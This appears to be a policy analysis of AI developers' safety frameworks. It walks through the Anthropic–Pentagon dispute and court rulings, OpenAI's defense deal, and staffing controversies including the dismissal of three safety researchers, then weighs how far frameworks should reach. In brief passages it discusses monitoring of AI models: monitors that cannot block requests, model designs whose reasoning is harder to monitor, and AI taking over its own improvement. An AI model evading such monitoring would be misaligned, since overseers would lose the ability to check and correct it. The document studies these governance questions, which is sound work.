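The Pentagon case began with a partnership that both sides considered successful. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

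Anthropic allowed these customers more uses than it allowed the public. The usage policy for these customers, the contract terms that list forbidden uses, permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025 the companies and Pentagon officials began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

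Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a mistake could have grave consequences. Chief executive Dario Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor if it could not accept these limits.

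The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having power over military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

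The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's position. It argues that decisions about war should remain with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander could reasonably worry about this during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits.

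The Pentagon said it did not want to do what Anthropic prohibited, so the practical disagreement was mostly about who would interpret and change the limits. Under "all lawful uses", the government would decide what the law allowed, and a change in the law could permit more uses without a new contract. Under Anthropic's terms, loosening the limits would require the company's agreement.

### The supply-chain-risk designations

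On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a vendor from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that its technology is essential to national security.

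Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations followed in the first week of March.

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during military operations, that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

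The designations were based on two laws that define supply-chain risk differently. A 2010 law, known as section 3252, defines it as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 uses broader language. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 act to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

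### The lawsuits

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and on August 27 she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process and that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

The evidence about the technology undermined the first justification in Michael's memo. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. By the end of the case, the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The fear of sabotage was also hard to believe because, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that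 the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model from defense work.

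Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority also gave little weight to the lack of a back door, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training and the Pentagon would need new versions. The judges found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

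Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts rather than at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed decisions in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law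 remains in force and the one under section 3252 does not.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but that the company has red lines against using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve OpenAI staff with security clearances. A few days later, after criticism, it added wording on the surveillance of Americans.

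OpenAI argued that this arrangement offered better protection than relying mainly on a usage policy. It has a good case on technical control, because a company that runs the model itself can update filters and may notice misuse. Anthropic could do neither once it had delivered Claude Gov. But the contract's published limits on weapons and surveillance refer largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, so they do not fully address Amodei's concern that surveillance law is out of date. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March.

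OpenAI has not said that the Preparedness Framework played any part in the agreement. Neither disputed use is a tracked category in that framework. A review might still have been necessary if the Pentagon's conditions differed enough from those in OpenAI's existing Safeguards Reports.

### Usage policies as an alternative to frameworks

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons came from its usage policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for either use because Anthropic reserves that document for catastrophic risks. A usage policy can cover a much wider range of harms than a safety framework because it does not require a test of dangerous capabilities. For example, a ban on mass surveillance applies to a model regardless of how capable it is.

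A usage policy may be only a promise by the customer. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov has a monitor that assigns risk scores to requests but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out.

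Usage policies are also easier to negotiate away than framework commitments. The Responsible Scaling Policy's amendment rules, such as board approval, do not apply to the usage terms in a customer's contract. Anthropic had loosened the terms for national security agencies before the dispute, and was ready to loosen them further. Its leaders chose to keep the last two limits, at a potential cost of billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but leaders with other priorities could have dropped both without amending the framework.

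The framework gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a duty to review deployment partnerships, and an agreement to put Claude on the Pentagon's platform seems to be one. But the court described months of emails and draft clauses in its account of the undisputed facts without mentioning the officer or the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a review took place privately, it had no visible influence on the outcome.

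Even careful reviewers might have approved the Pentagon's terms, because a contract that allowed mass surveillance would not conflict with any threshold in the policy. The "all lawful uses" clause would not have permitted anyone to make biological weapons, because that is illegal.

The officer would have had more to examine in Claude Gov's technical safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped arrange suitable access. If the biological filters caused those refusals, as seems likely for a public health agency, the Responsible Scaling Policy governed the exemption. So the framework probably covered the dispute over the agency's access, which the parties resolved quietly, but not the two limits that led to the lawsuits.

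Anthropic's policy may come to cover more military uses. One of its thresholds concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic expects this risk "may come to apply" to systems within government. A model that controlled weapons with little supervision could meet that description. Amodei's argument that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare would then be relevant to the contract review as well as the usage policy.

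### Who uses a model and who decides about its safeguards

Some partnerships give a model new users but leave its developer in charge of the safeguards. Others transfer decisions about safeguards and limits to the partner, with little change in who uses the model. The table shows the main decisions for each kind of partnership.

| Decision | What governed it | Did it add users? | Who decided about safeguards or limits? |
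|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test in India | Joint board's process and license contract | Yes | Microsoft, without the board's prior approval |
| Anthropic's delivery of Claude Gov | Usage policy and contracts | Yes | Anthropic set the terms, but could not enforce them technically |
| The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" | Contract negotiations and Hegseth's January order | Mostly no | The Pentagon would have, within the law |
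| OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon | Contract | Yes | OpenAI kept its safeguards, and the law largely set the limits |

Frameworks can handle new users fairly well. The developer can test whether its filters suit the new users, restrict access if the filters do not, and change the safeguards later if someone gets around them. OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions already calls for this kind of review.

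Transferring decisions to a partner is harder to correct because the developer may no longer be able to act on what it learns. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in a model that a partner was running on its own systems, the developer could add a filter for its other customers within days but would have to persuade the partner to install it. Contract reviewers would therefore need to check, before anyone signs, whether the developer could still add safeguards, learn about misuse and withdraw the model.

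The answers may differ between partners. Microsoft had no public mandate to decide alone whether an OpenAI model was ready for users in India. An elected government has a much stronger claim to decide how its military uses a tool, though this does not mean a company must supply the tool regardless of the terms.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a developer to keep the power to change its model under a government contract. The Pentagon's reasons for the designation included Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and the majority held that good motives were no defense. A framework that required a company to tighten a model's safeguards whenever new dangers appeared could give the government similar grounds for excluding the company. California's safety law would offer little protection, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal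 contract.

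## Hiring, pay and dismissal of staff

Even a developer that keeps full control of its safeguards needs employees who can run them and will report problems. Staffing determines who can reach model weights and other sensitive systems, how many people and how much computing power go into safety work, and whether employees can object to a decision without risking their jobs or their shares. OpenAI has had public disputes over safety resources and employees' freedom to object, and both have involved questions about access.

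### Who has access

Any employee with access to sensitive systems could steal from them, and an outsider could take over that employee's account. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If the allegation is true, any screening OpenAI did when hiring the engineer was not enough.

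Staff can also keep access they no longer need. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around October 1, 2026, described an example in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department did not. A framework could require the company to remove access within a few days of a change in duties and to check the full list of who has access every quarter. System logs would show whether the company had complied.

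Restricting access to a system leaves fewer employees able to notice that something is wrong with it. Anthropic accepted some of this drawback in July 2026, when it stopped guaranteeing fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance.

### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving the 20 percent. According to those people, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

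The promise was hard to check because its wording could be read in several ways. Suppose a company can use 100 units of computing power a year when it makes such a promise, and its capacity then doubles every year. The table shows how much computing power a safety team would receive.

| Meaning of "20 percent" | First year | Fourth year | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 20 units | 20 units | 5.3% |
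| A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread evenly over four years | 5 units | 5 units | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the capacity at the time | 20 units | 160 units | 20% |

OpenAI's wording rules out the last reading, although people who shortened the promise to "20 percent of its computing power" may have understood it that way. The other two readings differ by a factor of four. OpenAI published no regular figures on the team's chip use, so outsiders had to rely on what employees told reporters.

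OpenAI's expanded monitoring in August 2026 used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company could make such a rule clearer with a fixed ratio of this kind, promising not to start a training run unless it had set aside that share of computing power for monitoring. The amount would then grow with the danger, and a reviewer could compare the computing power for monitoring with that for the run itself.

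Computing power is of little use without people who know how to use it. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left by August 2024. He couldn't explain every resignation, but he described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company by then, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

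Most of these people resigned, so a rule against layoffs would not have kept them. A framework could still require the company to reassess its safeguards whenever a safety team loses a certain share of its members.

### The non-disparagement agreements

Some of the people who left OpenAI could not freely explain why. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who did not sign within 60 days could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the periodic sales that were their only way to turn this equity into cash, so even those who had kept their equity had a reason to stay quiet.

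Kokotajlo refused to sign, although by his own account the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologized and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that his signature was on corporate documents that allowed it. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements. The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, so the fact that it never did is only a partial defense.

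In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticizing them over safety, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also asked for protection for employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

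OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline meets part of the request by letting employees warn the company anonymously, but it doesn't give them an outside expert to consult, a gap that became important two years later.

OpenAI had already had a dispute with an employee over contact with outsiders. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about protecting model weights and research secrets from espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it. By his account, OpenAI later dismissed him over a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

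### The dismissals of October 2026

All three researchers dismissed in 2026 worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can follow and check a model's written reasoning, and both helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang co-led the program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and let outsiders look at them.

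When the dismissals became public on October 1, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. On October 9 the company said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

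More details came out through the press and a letter from Congress. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly examined the personal phones of all three and learned that they had used disappearing messages on the Signal app to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

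The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In their letter of October 8, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of an article about a new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

Each gave a different account of why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told the reason was her access to the executive's email. According to the letter, she had accidentally opened a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove the access. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. His work on agreements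 between companies had required extensive contact with outsiders. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Contact with METR is at most part of the explanation, because only Korbak reported hearing that it was the reason, and the Signal chats were with someone at a different organization.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff tell outsiders, because a leaked design could help a rival or a thief. Disappearing messages make it harder to check what someone shared, but many people use them for privacy, and using them doesn't prove a leak. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same secrets or exposing private details about former employees.

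On the public evidence, however, the researchers' account is more specific than OpenAI's, and parts of it could be checked. Wang's requests to IT should have left records, and the executive could confirm or deny her report about the message. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified a document that any of the three improperly shared. The researchers' account is self-interested, so none of this proves that OpenAI retaliated against them. But the case leaves the remaining employees unsure which contacts could get them fired, which can discourage warnings even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

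In their letter, twenty House Democrats also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two employees had told OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, OpenAI later replayed the attack with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI didn't have to address the employees' objection before continuing the tests.

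### What the rules said about contact with METR

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about whether there were clear rules. OpenAI referred to "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time". Both could be partly right, because a general ban on sharing confidential information can be clear without specifying how much an employee may tell an evaluator the company has invited in. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the relevant policies and the dates they took effect.

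The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible, but it has no rule about what employees may tell an evaluator. Its channel for reporting violations would probably not have protected Korbak, who has not described his conversations with METR as reports of a violation.

California's whistleblower law has a similar limit. It probably protects employees who investigate serious safety incidents, but not for what they tell an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee who secretly reports a danger to the government may therefore be better protected than one who openly helps an evaluator the company hired.

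The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. It would be hard to interpret the committee's approval right as covering the dismissal of three employees.

The public record does not show what OpenAI's arrangement with METR said about contact with individual employees. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting METR's access. This does not appear to have happened. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company within agreed limits. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

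Such an agreement could also protect staff if it specified which employees may speak to the evaluator, what they may discuss and through which channels. OpenAI and the evaluator could each keep a record of the contact. An employee who stayed within those limits would then have a strong defense against dismissal, and the company could more easily show that someone had gone beyond them. But narrow limits could prevent a useful conversation, especially in an emergency nobody had planned for.

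### What Anthropic's rules would cover

Anthropic has firmer written rules on employee agreements, though it once used clauses like OpenAI's. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic added this commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October, so changing it requires board approval and a public record.

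The rule restricts only one kind of clause. Confidentiality obligations remain, so a former employee may say that Anthropic's safeguards are weak but could still get into trouble for revealing the test results that prove it. The rule also doesn't cover who may sell shares or when.

Anthropic's reporting channel covers potential violations of the policy. An employee who thinks Anthropic is following a policy that allows something dangerous has no violation to report. The channel would therefore exclude many objections to decisions the policy barely covers, such as a large compute commitment or an investment from the Gulf. Anthropic has a general forum for safety concerns, but has not attached the same reporting duties to it.

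These rules would probably not have settled the OpenAI case. Korbak was working with an outside evaluator, and Wang's dispute was about an email account, so neither had clearly made the kind of report that Anthropic protects. A ban on retaliation also depends on the motive for a dismissal, so a company can deny retaliation by giving a different reason, such as a breach of confidentiality. The employee may then need a court to find out what happened.

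### Shares and the willingness to pause

The agreements of 2024 used equity to discourage criticism, but owning shares can affect an employee's judgment even without such an agreement. Someone with $3 million in unsold shares would lose $600,000 if a pause cut the share price by a fifth. Career concerns add to the pressure, because researchers build their reputations on the models they release and many could not do the work they were hired for during a long pause. Leaders who favored a pause would also have to worry about staff leaving for a rival that was still training models.

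The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The crisis had put at risk an expected sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But nobody had proposed a pause, the board had explained its decision poorly, and many employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because their colleagues had.

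There is also evidence that employees will support slower development. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up part of one's wealth, and slowing the whole industry would harm each company less than pausing alone. Still, owning shares did not stop these employees from expressing a view that could lower the share price.

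Shareholders would also lose money if a model caused a disaster, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, while the harm to other people could be far greater. Employees who sell their shares before a disaster avoid even that loss.

Wealth can also make people more independent, because someone who has already sold shares can afford to resign. By this reasoning, the greatest pressure comes from shares that an employee has not yet received or can't sell. Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually let its staff sell without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, though they can now see every day how investors react to a delay. Some employees give shares to charity, and Anthropic has matched donations. A donor gains less personally from a high share price but may still want the charity to receive as much as possible.

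Companies would find it hard to hire good researchers without offering shares, because rivals would still offer them, but they could more easily change the terms. For example, a company could promise that shares would continue to vest during a pause and that nobody who assesses a model's risks would receive a bonus for releasing it on time. These terms would stop the company from directly rewarding staff for ignoring a bad test result, though staff would still have an interest in a high share price.

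### Which staffing decisions can become rules

A reviewer can check compliance with a rule only if the rule depends on a fact recorded in a contract, a log or a budget. The table gives a possible rule for each kind of decision. None of these rules depends on a model's capabilities, so they could apply all the time.

| Decision | Rule that a reviewer could check | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
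| Access | Remove it within days of a change in duties | Misuse by people who need access |
| Computing power | Set aside a fixed ratio for monitoring each training run | Whether the monitoring works |
| Safety staff | Reassess safeguards if a team shrinks by a set share | Skill and experience |
| Departure | No limits on safety criticism, and no loss of earned shares | Fear of never working in the field again |
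| Contact with evaluators | Written topics, contacts and channels | Useful contact that nobody foresaw |
| Dismissal of safety staff | Written reasons to the employee and a board committee beforehand | The real motive |
| Pay | No release bonuses for people who assess risks | The effect of owning shares |

Minimum resources for safety work can be checked only if the company can't easily change what counts toward them. It could meet a staffing minimum by relabeling product engineers as safety researchers. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell who does which work. Computing power is easier to measure, but a company could still count ordinary product testing as safety work. A reviewer would therefore need to see what the staff and computing power are used for, as well as the totals.

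The rule on dismissals would inform the board committee without giving it a veto. It would have to let the company suspend someone before sending the reasons, because a company sometimes has to remove an employee's access at once. In the OpenAI case, such a rule would have given Korbak a written explanation to answer, and the committee could have asked METR whether it had received anything improper.

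Hiring is harder to write rules for than pay or dismissal. A framework can require background checks and relevant experience, but no test shows whether a candidate will recognize an unfamiliar danger or speak up when a launch is close. Quotas for people with particular views on AI risk would be easy to game and could leave a team without anyone to challenge its assumptions.

Strict screening for outside ties could also exclude some of the most useful candidates. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. A security officer might see those ties as a leak risk, but they also helped qualify the three to work with outside safety organizations.

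## Arguments for a wide or a narrow scope, tested on the cases

Rules on staff access, pay or dismissals would extend a framework well beyond capability thresholds, and people who work on frameworks disagree about whether that would help. Some want frameworks to cover only the risks of models, so that the rules remain few and checkable. Others want them to cover the whole organization, as risk management does in aviation and nuclear power. A third group would leave corporate decisions to boards, contracts and the law.

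### The case for keeping frameworks narrow

Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused and is also wary of too much detail. It found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who debated the meaning of "insiders" with Habryka, worked on version 3.0 of the policy and has defended this approach at length. He thinks any rigid commitment can backfire because a company writes it before knowing the circumstances. If the rule is badly aimed, staff spend time on it that would have reduced risk more elsewhere. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given commercial cost, because expensive rules with small benefits lose support.

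In Karnofsky's experience, a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Making Anthropic's biological filters hard to get around was such a goal. The older policy also implied that the company would have to protect its model weights from state attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to do that without something close to a pause in development.

The same reasoning applies to scope. Each added clause on loans or hiring could be a bad rule, and the safety specialists who draft frameworks may know little about either subject. Anthropic's 2023 promise about its finances is a good example of a bad rule, because it set no length for a pause.

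But Karnofsky's success story also shows that a narrow goal can affect much of a company. To make the filters work, Anthropic needed help from the engineers who run its products, the staff who handle customers' exemption requests, and the people who work with outside companies that offer Claude. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across many departments. A supporter of narrow scope could conclude that a few well-chosen goals will lead a company to address the relevant corporate decisions, even if the framework doesn't list them. The labeling platforms are a counterexample, since nobody had connected them with the goal.

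### The case for covering the whole organization

SaferAI, a group that studies how companies manage AI risk, bases its framework on risk management in older industries. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize AI companies for generally ignoring what those industries have learned. Their framework starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk a company will accept. One example is a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation rules are far stricter, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

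The company then uses a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on hacking tasks, to measure how dangerous the model could be, and a key control indicator to measure how well the safeguards work. Under the scheme, the company's risk tolerance and the model's measured abilities determine the minimum strength of the safeguards. If the company can't reach that minimum, it must pause development.

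This scheme would catch the hypothetical move of model weights to a cheaper data center. The required level of security stays the same because the model's abilities and the company's risk tolerance haven't changed, but the actual level falls below it. The company would have to improve the site's security or stop, even without a rule covering leases. The example is a good argument for measuring safeguards continuously, but a weaker one for listing corporate decisions in a framework, since the measurement would reveal the shortfall without such a list.

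A large compute commitment is different because it changes neither the model's abilities nor the strength of its filters. But the scheme's last resort is to stop development, and a company that can't afford to stop has lost that option. Mowshowitz made a similar objection to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He wrote that the mechanisms for keeping a pause possible were gone, and he feared that the company would no longer even consider one.

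One could extend SaferAI's scheme by treating the ability to pause as a safeguard with its own minimum. A company might require that it always be able to pay its bills for twelve months without releasing a new model. A contract that shortened this period to nine months would then break the company's rules, just as a badly guarded data center would.

Campos and colleagues also want each risk to have an owner, the board to oversee how senior managers deal with risk, and auditors to be independent enough to challenge them. These organizational rules do not by themselves determine whether a loan needs a safety review.

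International standards also give the wide view some support. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management. The standards hold top management accountable for managing risk and assign oversight to a separate body. They also stress that a company must allocate enough resources across the whole firm. Most of the frameworks were ambiguous about resource allocation or did not address it explicitly.

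The comparison also shows why it is difficult to define a framework's scope as "the whole organization." Frontier AI is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it alongside many other products. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on adapting responsibilities to these different structures. At Google, a rule covering all financing decisions would include many that have nothing to do with AI.

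Standards bodies publish separate standards for risk management and for management systems. Ziosi and colleagues mostly set aside the management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, because these govern an organization's processes overall, and risk management is only one component. A company could likewise keep its rules on finance and purchasing in a separate document that refers to the safety framework. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that risk management standards often remain abstract and change slowly. Frameworks are ahead of the standards in some areas, such as outside testing of models, which the standards rarely cover.

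Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both papers and the evaluation of published frameworks described below, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### The case for boards, contracts and law

Anthropic's proposals for regulation give some support to the third view. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which developers had to argue that their systems were safe and whether the arguments were good enough.

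*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. None of these is a rule on loans, leases or hiring. But an evaluator with an employee's access might notice a badly secured hosting site, and a legal speed limit would also bind a company's rivals, which would answer the main objection to pausing alone.

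Amodei's essay supports the more modest claim that one company's voluntary rules can't replace the law, not the claim that frameworks should ignore corporate decisions. The stronger version of the third view relies on what other institutions already do well. Boards know the company's finances, contracts bind partners that have never agreed to its framework, and courts can enforce both contracts and laws.

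But these institutions have their own purposes, so a decision can satisfy every one of them and still weaken safety. Export officials check where chips go, and a prospectus informs investors about their financial risk. Neither has to address whether a company could still pause training.

Leaders can also be careful without any rule, and the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported may be an example. Such discretion is quick and flexible, but outsiders can't rely on it, because the next leaders may use it differently.

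### The 2025 evaluation of published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what companies have promised. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria derived from the SaferAI scheme. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. A score of 0 percent means a framework does not mention a practice, and 100 percent means it meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

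The researchers read only the frameworks, not the companies' model reports or research papers, and took each promise at face value. They gave a company less credit for writing that it "may consider" a step than for writing that it will take the step.

| | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve companies | 18% | 20% |
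| All the best existing provisions combined | 54% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the last row by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. The gap between these top scores and the median was widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. They suggest that companies could borrow many governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, while some methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet.

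Few companies had done so. Exceptions included OpenAI's board committee on safety and the yearly external audits promised by G42, the Emirati company building the Stargate UAE cluster. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company had clearly set up a central office to coordinate all its work on AI risk.

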